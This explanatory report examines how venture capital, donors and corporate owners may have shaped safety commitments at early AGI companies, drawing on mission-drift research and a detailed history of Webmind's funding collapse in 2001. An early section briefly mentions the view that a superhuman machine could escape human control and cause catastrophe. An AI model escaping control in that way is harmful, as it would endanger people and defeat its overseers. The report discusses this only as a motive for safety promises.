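# How investor pressure shaped safety commitments at early artificial general intelligence companies

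## What is an AGI company, and what power do its investors hold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. From the late 1990s, a few companies made building such a machine their stated goal. They could not expect to sell it for years, so each needed funding from relatives, wealthy individuals, venture capital funds, donors or a large technology company. Some of these companies also made promises about safety, because their founders thought the machine might do great harm. People who fund a company usually gain some say over what it does, so they may have influenced those promises.

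The first of these companies is slightly older than the name "AGI". Ben Goertzel, who had already founded Webmind, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about powerful, broadly capable AI. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

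The opposite of AGI is narrow AI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, a program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. There is no agreed boundary between narrow and general AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" but offered no definition or test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. According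 to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, which is a reason to treat them with some care.

A company that sells speech recognition or fraud detection can release an early version and use the revenue to improve it. The early AGI companies had no such version to sell, and nobody knew whether AGI was ten years away or fifty. Other startups also lose money for a long time, such as Uber and Airbnb, which the law professor Emilie Aguirre (2025) mentions in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*. Both took many years to make a profit, but their investors could watch rides and bookings grow. An AGI laboratory had papers and demonstrations to show, which are much harder to value.

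The other difference was the possible danger to outsiders. Some researchers held that a machine able to outsmart people in every domain could escape control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Others thought ordinary care would be enough, and others dismissed the worry. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who review all these positions, also describe a race in which everyone is safer if every project keeps high safety standards, but each project gains by skimping on safety if that gets it to AGI first. An investor's return depends on one company doing well, but an accident could harm anyone.

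A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise that limits how a company builds, uses, releases or governs its AI for the sake of safety. A ban on military uses made for safety reasons would count, and so would a board with the power to halt a release. A stated hope of benefiting humanity would not count, because it doesn't rule anything out. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active AGI projects in 2020, about half of them in private corporations. More than half of the projects stated humanitarian goals, but most had no visible engagement with safety, even though a project counted as engaged if it only said that it supported other people's safety work.

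The ventures that matter most to this history are these:

| Venture | Years | Main funders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Late 1990s to 2001 | Relatives, angels and other private investors | Ran out of money and closed |
| Adaptive A.I. | From 2001 | Its founder, Peter Voss, and private investors | Moved into call-centre automation |
| Novamente | From 2001 | Contract work for companies and government agencies | Part of its code became the open-source project OpenCog in 2008 |
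| DeepMind | From 2010 | Venture funds and wealthy individuals, then Google | Google bought it in 2014 and still runs it |
| OpenAI | From 2015 | Donors, then Microsoft, venture funds and others | Began as a nonprofit; since 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests |

### Who pays, and what they want back

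The first investors are usually relatives and angels. An angel is a wealthy individual who invests personal money in a very young company. Angels have no backers of their own to repay, so they can be patient, and some funded AGI research partly because the subject fascinated or frightened them. Few can keep funding a company for long, though. Aguirre notes that angel money generally falls well short of what a growing company needs, and that banks decline to lend to firms so likely to default.

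Venture capital fills that gap. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and must return cash to its own backers, usually within about ten years. Some of these funds call themselves impact investors because they seek a social result as well as a financial return, but Aguirre found that they generally have the same timetable and the same need for a lucrative sale.

Donors get no shares, so they have nothing to sell. They want the recipient to pursue its stated purpose, and they have power over it because they can stop giving. That power can be considerable when one person supplies much of the budget.

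A strategic investor is an operating company that invests partly to gain technology, customers or supply. The main example is Microsoft, which both funded OpenAI and sold it computing power. Such an investor may be willing to wait longer for a return than a venture fund would. But because it wants to use what the laboratory makes, a promise to delay or withhold a model directly affects its own business.

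A corporate parent owns the company outright. It can fund research for decades from the profits of its other businesses and has no need to sell its shares in the company. It can also reorganise the company or cut its budget, unless the terms of the purchase forbid this.

### How a venture fund works

The managers of a venture fund, called general partners, invest mostly other people's money. They raise it from pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families. These investors, called limited partners, typically put in $5 million to $50 million each, according to Aguirre. The managers take a yearly fee, usually 2% of the fund, and 20% of any profit. On a $100 million fund, the fee comes to $2 million a year (NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 2025). It pays salaries whether or not the fund makes a profit. Managers can become rich from their 20% share, but they receive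 it only if some of the companies sell for far more than the fund paid.

Managers buy stakes in new companies during a fund's first two to four years, then put more money into the ones that are doing well. By the tenth year they should have sold everything and handed the cash to the limited partners. Extensions are common, however, and Aguirre cites estimates of twelve to fourteen years for the average fund. An exit is the sale or stock-market listing that turns shares into cash. The NYU guide warns that a fund in its eighth year may want a quick exit. It may even favour a sale that is too early for the company but good for the fund's overall results.

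Most of the companies in a fund will disappoint, so a few have to make up for the rest. Aguirre cites an estimate that about 6% of investments produce some 60% of all returns, and gives the example of a fund that invests $10 million in each of ten startups and ends up with 20% of each. If all ten sell for $100 million each, their founders will be very happy, but the fund gets back $200 million. Doubling its money over ten years is a return of about 7% a year, which an ordinary stock-market index fund would have matched.

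In a more realistic case, five companies fail, three sell for $150 million each, one sells for $250 million and one sells for $700 million. The fund receives $280 million, still short of the threefold return that equals about 12% a year. If the best company sells for $1 billion instead, the fund receives $340 million, or roughly 13% a year before fees. Without that company, it would receive $140 million, or just over 3% a year. A company that aims only to be useful and mid-sized therefore adds very little to such a fund's return.

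Investors rarely provide all the money at the start. They fund a stretch of work, and then the company has to raise another round, from them or from new investors, at a price that depends on how well it seems to be doing. A laboratory without revenue has to do this repeatedly.

Along with their shares, investors obtain control rights such as board seats and vetoes, often out of proportion to their stake. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) summarises a survey of almost nine hundred venture capitalists, who said they make few concessions on board control, the right to buy into later rounds, or liquidation preferences, which pay investors ahead of founders and staff when a company sells for a low price. To show how these powers affect founders, Gornall cites earlier research in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive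 when they listed on the stock market.

### What waiting costs

Fund managers care about how soon a gain arrives as well as how large it is. The yearly return is the multiple of the original money, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. A tenfold gain works out to about 58% a year if it comes after five years, 26% after ten and 12% after twenty. A twenty-year investment would have to return a hundred times the original money to earn 26% a year.

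A return of 12% a year would be respectable for a whole fund, but it is far too low for the single winner that has to make up for five failures. In the full paper on the survey, Gompers, Gornall and their co-authors report that investors required an average return of 31% a year on a deal, or 5.5 times their money, though the two averages come from overlapping but different groups of respondents. At 31% a year, money grows to 5.5 times the original amount in a little over six years. Over twenty years, an investor would need about 220 times the original amount to earn the same rate.

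Only 56% of the firms said they adjust their targets for the time to an exit, while 23% use the same target for every deal and 9% use no financial measure. Firms that don't adjust for time still have to work within the fund's closing date.

A venture fund cannot easily wait for a twenty-year project, but it can fund the early part of one if somebody will buy its shares at a high price before the work is finished. The fund therefore needs a buyer for its shares in an AGI company within ten years or so, even if AGI comes later or never. This could push the company to seek a large corporation with cash to buy them, or to develop a product that makes the company look valuable. Either might conflict with a promise to go slowly, though neither has to.

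### Four ways money can act on a promise

Investors can change a company's safety commitments even if nobody mentions safety. Their influence can come from distinct sources, including explicit demands, contractual rights, the company's need to raise its next funding round, and investors' choice of which companies to fund.

An investor makes an explicit demand by telling the company to make, weaken or drop a promise. Good evidence of this would be an email or board minutes from the time, or testimony under oath. A founder's recollection years later is weaker evidence, especially if the company failed and the founder would rather blame the investors. The absence of a written demand does little to show that none was made, since people often make awkward requests by phone.

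A contractual right can influence a company even if nobody uses it, because managers who know that an investor can veto a new share issue or help remove the chief executive will consider that before they propose anything. The evidence for this kind of power is the text of the contract and any record of someone invoking the right or threatening to. The wording can matter a great deal. The programmer Simon Willison has collected successive versions of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In one of them, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until AGI, and a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. The end of those rights therefore depended on a term with no generally accepted definition. The two companies amended their agreement again in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

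The need to raise another funding round can influence a company even when no investor makes a demand and no contract term requires a change. Managers see cash running low, guess what the next investor will pay for, and quietly delay anything that might spoil the pitch. Internal plans linking a policy change to an upcoming round would be strong evidence of this influence. Weaker evidence would be safety commitments that loosen before each round and hold while the company has cash. Companies often raise money just when a rival has pulled ahead, so the rival may be the real cause of the loosening. The ideal comparison is with a laboratory that faces the same rivals but has secure funding, and few of those exist.

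Selection is even harder to see. If investors pass over every founder who insists on a right to stop the work, the companies they fund will have made weaker promises from the beginning and will never quarrel with their investors about them. Someone studying only those companies would conclude that investors had not affected safety. The evidence would have to come from rejected founders' pitch documents and investors' notes on why they declined. There would be many rejected founders to study, because venture firms consider roughly 100 companies for each one they fund, by Gompers and Gornall's figures. Selection can also favour caution, when a donor or angel investor who fears AGI backs only founders who share that fear. Selection may well be the most powerful of the four, because it acts before a company has made any commitments.

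Private companies leave few records of their investors' influence. Aguirre calls startups "highly shrouded", with few disclosure rules, little regulatory oversight and a culture of secrecy. Aguirre needed more than five years and over 150 interviews to get an inside view of six firms. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who had only published information, caution that most corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, although many presumably sought it. For the AGI companies, much of the inside evidence comes from founders' accounts, journalists and lawsuits. Lawsuits make private emails public, but lawyers choose exhibits that help their case, and people tend to sue companies with enough money to justify a suit. For a small firm that closed in 2001, the evidence is mostly the memories of people who worked there.

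## What does research say about mission drift in venture-backed firms?

Mission drift is the gradual loss of an organisation's social purpose in favour of revenue or growth. Most research on it concerns businesses with goals such as cutting waste or selling healthy food to poor families, and none of the studies below looked inside an AGI company. But like those goals, a safety commitment costs the company time or money now, and most of the people it protects are outsiders who pay nothing for it.

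Aguirre argues that mission drift in companies like Plum Organics starts when they take venture capital, although people usually look for the cause in later events, such as an acquisition. Plum, a baby food company, had venture investors who liked its social aims, and it gave away a package of food for each premium one it sold. It also held B Corp certification, which an outside body grants to companies with good social performance. Campbell Soup bought Plum in 2013 for $250 million. A few years later Plum quietly gave up the certification, and in 2021 Campbell sold the company at a loss.

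### Six companies with social goals

Aguirre based the argument on six companies in fields including food, consumer goods, computing and cryptocurrency. All had stated social goals at the start, and all had sold shares to outsiders. Aguirre studied two in depth. One was Buffer, which sells software for managing social media accounts, chosen because it had kept its goals unusually well. The other, given the pseudonym Pantry Mate, sells software to commercial kitchens, and Aguirre chose it without knowing how it would turn out.

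For a month in early 2020, Aguirre had a desk and a key card at Pantry Mate's offices, shadowed the chief executive and sat in on meetings, including hiring interviews. Aguirre then continued observing remotely until January 2025. Most of the study's interviews come from this one company. Aguirre compared what people said with what they did in meetings, and with pitch decks, financial statements and internal messages. This strengthens the study, because founders who have dropped a promise may remember their reasons as better than they were.

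Pantry Mate's founders wanted to reduce food waste and make work less stressful for kitchen workers and their own staff. Early on, they hired a head of sustainability and won a state grant to help customers track the food they threw away. They then raised more than $14 million in a Series A, a startup's first large round of venture funding. The money came from a traditional venture fund and from an impact fund that the founders had sought out because they wanted a socially conscious investor.

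After the round, the social projects ended one by one. The company removed the head of sustainability from its executive team, and several months later it dismissed her when it laid off a fifth of its workforce. The state grant ended and nothing replaced it. The founders also tried a four-day week but dropped it after three months, even though people agreed that it had improved well-being and the chief executive still supported it and saw no problem with productivity. Staff who worried about investors' returns opposed it. One senior manager said that anyone who wanted the "slow grow, low risk route" should not join a venture-backed company. Another employee recalled being "so panic stricken" after the Series A, because the money would soon run out and the company had to concentrate on winning.

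Neither fund had asked for any of this. The partner at the impact fund was "very unsettled" by the dismissal and supported it only if the founders explained how they would make up for the loss. About two years after investing, the impact fund worried that Pantry Mate no longer belonged in its portfolio because the company's social performance had weakened so much.

The investors did make one demand. A venture capitalist told Aguirre that the investors had told the company to cut its costs by a set percentage and make its cash last longer, because new funding had dried up across the market. The founders could choose what to cut, so the demand didn't require them to abandon sustainability. But a small company that has to lose a fifth of its staff is likely to start with people who bring in no sales. The downturn may therefore explain part of what Aguirre attributes to the structure of venture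 capital.

### How goals fade when nobody opposes them

In Aguirre's explanation, a company that cannot survive without outside money takes it from a venture fund. Because the fund needs a large exit, the company adopts very steep growth targets. A Pantry Mate executive described the expected sales curve as a "hockey stick" and wondered how anyone could keep doubling sales forever.

A startup has few people, so the hours a programmer spends on a food-waste feature take time from the feature that a large customer wants. Managers put off the social work until the company has more money. But when new investors provide that money, they pay a higher share price and need an even larger exit, so the targets go up and managers put off the social work again. Meanwhile, employees learn to judge projects by their effect on growth and start objecting to the social ones without any prompting.

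In this account, the founders and investors can all be entirely sincere. Their emails would contain no order to drop the social goals, because the influence comes from the company's need for another funding round and from what its staff think that round requires.

Founders and investors at Pantry Mate often gave the same justification, that a company that goes out of business has no impact. Aguirre accepts that some impact is better than none, but replies that more impact would be better still, and that the argument excuses founders from looking for a way to pursue both goals. An AGI company could make a stronger version of the argument, that a careful laboratory that runs out of money may leave the field to careless ones. That could be true in a particular case, but the same argument could justify giving up almost any commitment.

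The explanation fits some of the other companies better than others. One of them, called Fresh Harvest (a pseudonym), planned to sell fresh food in rich neighbourhoods and use the profits to subsidise sales in poor ones. It raised more than $100 million over several rounds, some of it from socially conscious investors. The founder then restricted the business to richer areas and told staff to judge every decision on financial grounds alone. An employee who had been working with a local government to improve what poor children ate had to stop, under a rule that "if it's not profitable, we can't do it". The pressure on Fresh Harvest seems to have grown with each round, as Aguirre's account would predict.

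Aguirre found investors directly opposing a social goal at only one of the six companies, a cryptocurrency firm. Its founder hoped to build a more democratic internet, and deliberately chose investors with purely financial aims because he thought they would supply the expertise he lacked. He and the investors reached a deadlock almost immediately.

Two others lost most of their social purpose after larger companies bought them. One had promised its customers entirely organic food. After the sale, according to an employee, the buyer budgeted $20 for a case of Brussels sprouts when organic ones cost $80, and the promise became "mostly organic". Aguirre argues that the rush for growth had already left this company unable to protect its purpose, and then forced it to sell. That is plausible, since the company was losing a lot of money and would otherwise have closed. But an employee of the buyer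 recalled that the social purpose had been "pretty critical, pretty important" before the sale, and the clearest changes came afterwards. For these two companies, the usual explanation, that the buyer was responsible, fits the evidence about as well as Aguirre's.

### How Buffer kept its goals

Buffer's founders wanted to treat their employees well and run the company with unusual openness. They raised their Series A in December 2014, when Buffer already had about $4.6 million in annual revenue. Joel Gascoigne, the chief executive, writes in *We Spent $3.3M Buying Out Investors* (2018) that they took only $3.5 million, gave up 6.2% of the company and gave investors no board seat. The founders and early employees received $2.5 million of that money, which gave them less reason to push for a quick sale. Gascoigne also told investors that Buffer might never sell itself, list on the stock market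 or raise another round.

The lead investor, Collaborative Fund, had a stated interest in social goals and proposed a clause to deal with that possibility. Starting five years after the investment, the Series A investors could claim a 9% annual return from Buffer itself. Gascoigne did not realise at the time how much this clause would matter.

In 2015 Buffer hired quickly to keep up with startups that had far more funding, and ran into financial trouble. It laid people off instead of raising more money, and was profitable within months, but its growth slowed. Some of its leaders then discussed giving up parts of its culture to grow faster again. Gascoigne refused to compromise on remote work or transparency. His co-founder and the chief technology officer (CTO) left in early 2017. Buffer said in announcing their departure that the CTO had wanted a bigger team, senior hires, further funding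 rounds and a more traditional board.

This disagreement was among the managers, and the investors had no vote on it. But relations with Collaborative Fund worsened soon afterwards. During talks about the 9% clause, someone asked Gascoigne whether he would step down as chief executive if Buffer could not pay. He writes that the question "shocked me to my core", though he concedes that it may have been a reasonable business question.

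In July 2018, Buffer spent $3.3 million, about half its cash, to buy back roughly two-thirds of the Series A shares. The sellers made 40.5% in three and a half years, or about 10% a year. That would have satisfied a lender, but the venture investors Gompers and Gornall surveyed required an average of 31% a year on a deal.

Aguirre concludes that Gascoigne had to remove his venture investors to protect the company's goals, since a small round, friendly terms and a sympathetic fund had not been enough. Gascoigne says he also acted because Buffer's earliest backers had waited almost six years and wanted some money back, but the Series A shareholders could block payments to anyone else. Nine of the sixteen Series A investors kept their shares, so Buffer still had outside investors.

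The terms of the deal gave Gascoigne room to refuse, and Buffer's profits allowed him to keep refusing. By 2018 the company was making $400,000 to $500,000 a month and did not need a new investor's approval for its plans. It later introduced a four-day week and kept it, whereas Pantry Mate had abandoned the same policy within three months. This compares only two companies, which differed in many ways besides their investors. Buffer also stopped letting every employee read everyone else's email, an early practice that became unwieldy as the company grew, which suggests that growth alone can lead a company to give up some of its ideals.

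An AGI company in its research years could copy Buffer's contract, insisting on a small round and no investor on the board. But it would not have Buffer's revenue, so it could still need more money eighteen months later.

### Why impact investors do little better

Most impact funds need large exits as much as other venture funds do, so taking their money may not prevent mission drift. Their managers reconcile this need with their social aims by assuming that impact grows with financial success. One told Aguirre that a company that sells a hundred of its products has ten times the impact of one that sells ten. If that were right, an impact investor could choose a company with a good purpose and then push for growth like any other investor.

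Fresh Harvest is a clear counterexample, because it grew by leaving the poor neighbourhoods it was meant to serve. At Pantry Mate, more sales might mean less wasted food, but only if the programmers built features that reduced waste and the staff helped customers use them. The company's social goals could also conflict with each other, as when extra sustainability work made employees' jobs more stressful.

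Investors seemed not to notice these conflicts even while dealing with them. The same partner who demanded a plan after the sustainability chief's dismissal could not think of a company in the fund's portfolio whose social and financial goals had conflicted. His fund did have an unusual incentive to meet its social targets. If its investments missed them, the partners would have to donate part of their profits to charities working on the same problems. But the fund had not set the targets in advance and would not measure the results until near the end of its life, and the partner said it was too early to know how it was doing.

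Other researchers found a similar gap among the funds themselves. They compared the stated missions of eight impact-oriented venture investors with the 164 companies those investors had funded. For four of the investors, the investments did not match the mission. The sample is small, and a content analysis can't explain how the mismatch arose, but the finding suggests that an investor's stated mission is weak evidence of what it will support.

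If Aguirre is right about the cause, changing the terms of investment should help more than finding kinder investors. Aguirre proposes that funds tie their managers' pay to social targets set in advance and checked throughout, and that founders get a standard right to buy investors out at 7% to 10% a year. Simply giving funds a longer life would not work, because they would then need even larger exits.

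### Why early choices can last

Aguirre borrows two ideas from management research to explain why a company's first few years deserve so much attention. The first is path dependency, in which an early choice reinforces itself until it is very hard to reverse. A company that promises fast growth hires salespeople, signs customers and gives its staff shares that pay off only at an exit, all of which make it harder to slow down later. The second is imprinting, in which an organisation takes on features of the surroundings it began in and keeps them long after those surroundings have changed. A laboratory that began among venture capitalists might keep setting venture-style deadlines even after it became rich.

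Path dependency and imprinting could also help safety. A company that builds a strict review process while it is small, and hires people who expect one, may find the process hard to remove. But Aguirre uses the two ideas as reasons for studying young companies and did not measure either. A study of six companies over a few years could hardly settle how long an early influence lasts.

An early promise might also not last simply because the person who made it leaves. Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture capital and the professionalization of start-up firms*, used hand-collected data to compare Silicon Valley startups that had venture capital with those that didn't. The venture-backed companies were more likely to have formal personnel policies, stock options and a head of marketing. They were also more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner, whether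 the departure was friendly or hostile.

The study did not cover what happened to the founders' social goals, but it matters here because a young company's commitments often depend on one or two people. Gascoigne's refusal to compromise would have had little effect if he had already left. The cause of founders' departures is hard to establish. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) warns that founders may leave by choice, because the company's prospects look poor or because they would rather start another one. Venture funds may also choose companies that were going to need a professional manager anyway.

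### Owners who care but do not feel responsible

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) presents a theoretical model of owners who care about the harm their company does as well as their return. It contains no data on real companies.

In the model, a founder sells a company to many small shareholders. The company can then operate in a clean way or a dirty way. The dirty way makes more profit but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each person puts some weight λ on that damage, between zero and one, but only when they feel responsible for the decision. Someone who does feel responsible prefers the clean way if

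λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*.

Suppose a company can earn $100 million with a dirty method that causes $50 million in damage, or $80 million with a clean one. The clean method gives up $20 million to prevent $50 million of harm, so shareholders would vote for it if their λ, the weight they give to harm relative to profit, is above 0.4. If most shareholders have a λ of 0.6, the company stays clean and its shares are worth $80 million in total.

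A bidder could now offer $90 million, run the company the dirty way and keep the extra $10 million. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and accept the higher price. The company becomes dirty although most of its owners would have voted against it. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the market forces that push companies to maximise profit even when the owners care about other things.

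Whether the drift occurs depends on how shareholders think about right and wrong. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, it occurs if they judge an act only by its consequences, unless something prevents hostile takeovers. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule, and acted only as they could want everyone to act, might refuse to sell their shares.

A privately held AGI company does not face hostile bids on the stock market, so this version of amoral drift does not apply to it directly. But a venture fund similarly separates owners from decisions. A retired teacher whose pension fund has money in a venture fund might strongly prefer a cautious AGI company, but nobody will ask her, and she probably won't feel responsible for what the company does. Aguirre points out that Hart and Zingales also expect some drift without any takeover, because many directors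 believe the law obliges them to maximise share value. Hart and Zingales think this belief is mistaken.

In Hart and Zingales's theory, mission drift happens when control of the company changes hands, whereas in Aguirre's it starts when the company takes investors' money. Both theories could be right about the same company at different stages.

### Who pays for the social purpose?

How easily a company can drop its social goal may depend on how closely that goal is tied to its sales. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two ideal types of organisation that combine a charity's purpose with a business. A differentiated hybrid keeps its social work separate from its commercial work. An integrated hybrid pursues both goals through a single activity (Wolf and Mair, 2019). The 2014 paper is conceptual and does not measure how often either type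 drifts.

Fresh Harvest was close to the differentiated type, because rich customers were supposed to pay for poor ones. It could stop serving the poor and keep everything that made money. Pantry Mate was closer to the integrated type, at least for food waste, since the software it sold was also meant to reduce waste. But it still had to choose which features to build first, and its purpose weakened too, so integration seems to have given it only limited protection.

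AGI companies can have both arrangements. A laboratory that uses product revenue to fund a separate team of safety researchers has a differentiated structure. In a bad year, it could shrink that team without touching the product. A promise not to release a model until it passes certain tests is part of the commercial activity. Such a promise is harder to drop unnoticed, but keeping it could delay the company's main source of income. Ebrahim and colleagues identify two problems in governing such an organisation. It has to account for two kinds of performance, and it has to answer to several groups with different interests. Investors can point to revenue or a share price, while a board member who wants to defend safety often has to cite accidents that have not happened.

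### What AI entrepreneurs show their investors

*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) is the study closest in subject to the AGI companies. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American startups that used AI or predictive analytics. They counted a startup as young if it had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond a Series B funding round. The interviews covered fundraising, technical practice, regulation and the entrepreneurs' own values.

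Many of the entrepreneurs cared about scientific rigour and found that it did not help them raise money. Two had presented the scientific merits of their technology to investors, who dismissed the work as "science projects" or "high school projects". Others had learned to call their product "AI" because the word impressed people, even though one considered it "just a buzz word". They thought most investors and customers could not judge the technology. One described junior staff at venture firms as terrified of turning down the next Lyft and having to explain it to their boss five years later.

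The entrepreneurs said they maintained their standards inside the company. They described selecting data carefully and testing their models properly, and one had asked academics to check the results independently. Organisational researchers call this decoupling, where an organisation shows outsiders what they expect to see while its daily work follows different rules.

This is a more hopeful picture than Aguirre's, since the entrepreneurs at least tried to keep the pressure out of their daily work. But Winecoff and Watkins found that outside pressures and the companies' own constraints still influenced how the entrepreneurs built their models. An entrepreneur who exaggerates to investors might also have to deliver what the pitch promised later. The findings rely on what the entrepreneurs said about themselves, and few people would tell an interviewer that their testing was careless. The researchers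 also did not watch them work for years, as Aguirre did at Pantry Mate.

Decoupling could also run in the other direction. A company might publish impressive safety commitments because they appeal to customers, regulators or new recruits, even if the commitments have little effect on what its engineers do. An AGI company's public language, whether or not it changes, is therefore not enough to establish whether its practice has changed.

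### Four predictions for the AGI companies

Aguirre builds a theory and leaves it to others to test. All six companies had taken outside equity, so the study can't compare them with similar firms that never did. None had listed on the stock market. Buffer was included because it had succeeded, so its presence is not evidence of how often companies succeed. The companies' goals were also much less dramatic than preventing a catastrophe, and people may defend a promise more stubbornly when they believe that lives depend on it. With those reservations, the research suggests four things to look for in the AGI cases.

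Drift should begin in the months around a funding round and not only at exit, with commitments starting to weaken or the work behind them starting to lose staff and attention. A company that kept its commitments through several rounds and loosened them only after a sale would fit the older explanation better.

Mission drift should not require an explicit demand from investors, because most of the change should come from managers and employees who anticipate what investors will want. This prediction is hard to test, since a lack of written orders would not count against it. It needs positive evidence, such as staff saying at the time that they made a change because of what investors expected.

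Sympathetic investors are unlikely to prevent drift. Pantry Mate's impact fund, for example, asked for a plan but did not stop the dismissal. An AGI company whose investors fear AGI would probably still come under pressure if those investors needed an exit, or if the company would soon need money from people who don't share that fear. The best evidence against this would be an investor who accepted a lower return by using a veto or board seat to enforce a safety commitment.

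Companies that need no further funding rounds should resist mission drift better. This prediction is based largely on the case of Buffer, which could buy out its investors with its own profits. Few AGI companies have been in that position. For most of them, the nearest equivalent is a donor or corporate parent willing to fund them for many years, and either can make demands of its own. A laboratory with secure funding that gave up its commitments as quickly as one short of cash would be evidence against the prediction.

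## Why did Webmind run out of money in 2001, and what had it promised about safety?

Webmind ran out of money because it had a large staff and very little revenue, and two investments it was counting on fell through during the dot-com crash. It does not seem to have promised anything about safety, although its founder wrote about the subject.

Webmind began in New York in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation. The fullest account of the company is *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a memoir dated 9 April 2001, a week after Webmind closed. Events were fresh in Goertzel's mind, but he was also phoning possible investors at the time, which gave him a reason to describe the technology as nearly finished.

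### How Webmind raised its money

Goertzel, a former academic, wanted to build a thinking program called the AI Engine, which would read the internet and add its own ideas to it. His main business partner was Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street market analyst. They first tried and failed to raise money from venture capital firms. In early 1998 Pazer's family gave them enough money to last about three months.

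Then Tom Petzinger, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, wrote about the company. The article brought in no venture funds, but wealthy readers sent enough money for another half-year. When that ran low, the friend who had introduced Goertzel to Petzinger made a large loan at the last minute. The loan lasted until early 1999, when a small Chicago venture firm invested. One of the firm's partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. More than once in this period, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the company had to pay its staff.

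Goertzel thought few of these investors understood the project. The exceptions included two psychologists, Frank Mosca and Terry Marks. Most of the others simply saw clever people doing something exciting during a boom. A partner at the Chicago firm used to call Webmind "the best cocktail party investment" people would ever see, because if it failed they could still talk about having been in on an interesting swindle. The firm wanted to invest more, but the founders argued the amount down because they expected revenue soon and thought more capital would be easy to find.

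In April 1999 Intelligenesis (1999) announced that Andy Siciliano, a former senior executive at Swiss Bank Corporation, would be its chief executive. According to the memoir, he invested a substantial sum, and he and his associates paid many of the bills from then on. The company had just over 50 staff when he arrived and 130 at its peak, 60 of them in Brazil. It reportedly raised about $20 million in all, but Goertzel doesn't say how much came from each source.

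### Selling parts of an unfinished mind

The founders planned from the start to supplement investment by selling products based on the AI Engine while they were still building it. Pazer suggested the first product, a program that would read the news and combine it with price data to forecast financial markets.

The trade journalist John Rogers reported the company's early test results for this Market Predictor. Adding text to five trading models had supposedly raised their profits by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and increased the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. Results like these are likely to make a buyer suspicious. Goertzel recalls meeting after meeting in which people looked fascinated but didn't write a cheque, because the field was full of frauds and clever people fooling themselves. Even with Siciliano's reputation behind it, the Market Predictor ended up running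 only one small hedge fund.

In early 1999 the company turned to financial message boards, where it hoped to pick out the messages worth reading. The engineers first tried using the Market Predictor, assuming that any message that helped to forecast prices must be good. This worked badly, because a hundred messages calling Microsoft terrible might well predict a fall in its share price, but nobody would want to read them. The team then wrote separate software to sort messages into categories. When this didn't sell either, they turned it into a general tool for sorting documents, the Webmind Classification System. During 2000 it found a few customers, including the American office of a Swiss bank. Engineers spent weeks or months helping each customer use it before the company realised that it should charge for their time.

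Over time, these products came to use less of the AI Engine. In 1998 the founders had assumed that everything they sold would run on it, according to *Digital Intuition*, a technical history of the project by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues. But they found that simpler programs could forecast markets and sort text quite well using a few pieces of the engine's code. The engine itself was too slow to put inside most products. At best, it could work out how words and concepts were related and export the results as a kind of thesaurus for the simpler programs.

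The need for revenue therefore created a second company inside the first, with its own engineers and sales staff. There is no sign that an investor demanded this. Rogers describes the firm as still privately funded and already aiming at Wall Street. Pazer had cancelled an earlier product for organising companies' knowledge because, she said, nothing of that kind was making money. In the 1999 announcement, Goertzel said that applications had to focus on finance "right now" while the core AI work continued. As in Aguirre's account of Pantry Mate, the managers worked out for themselves what the company's finances required.

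Unlike Pantry Mate's sustainability work, the original project kept its staff. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, June 2000) described its researchers "raising" the program much as parents raise a child. In March 2001 about 45 people were still working on the AI Engine, 30 of them in Brazil. Some colleagues outside the group resented how much time and money the project had taken.

### The two investments that failed

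In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to become a strategic investor in Webmind. It would put in money, use Webmind's software in its own systems and help sell the software in its home country. The two sides then negotiated over minor terms for eight months. Goertzel admits that Webmind meanwhile did not look for other investors as hard as it should have.

Meanwhile the dot-com boom was ending. The Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most internet companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost nearly two-thirds of its value by the time Webmind closed. Many of the internet startups that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off staff, and large companies waited to see what would happen before buying software.

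The media company then withdrew. According to a Webmind notice that April, the two companies were arranging to wire the money, a sum in the millions, at the time. Goertzel offered to concede every disputed point and even to change the business to suit the investor, but it made no difference. He never learned why, but guessed that the state of the American technology industry had frightened the investor.

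Siciliano's friends put together a replacement funding round, and the company hired a team of experienced salespeople. But much of this money also fell through, after the news reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind had large debts, so any new investment would have to pay for old bills as well as new work. Over about a month, managers laid people off in batches, including many of their own friends. The programmers in Brazil knew little of this until they learned by e-mail from New York that it was their last day.

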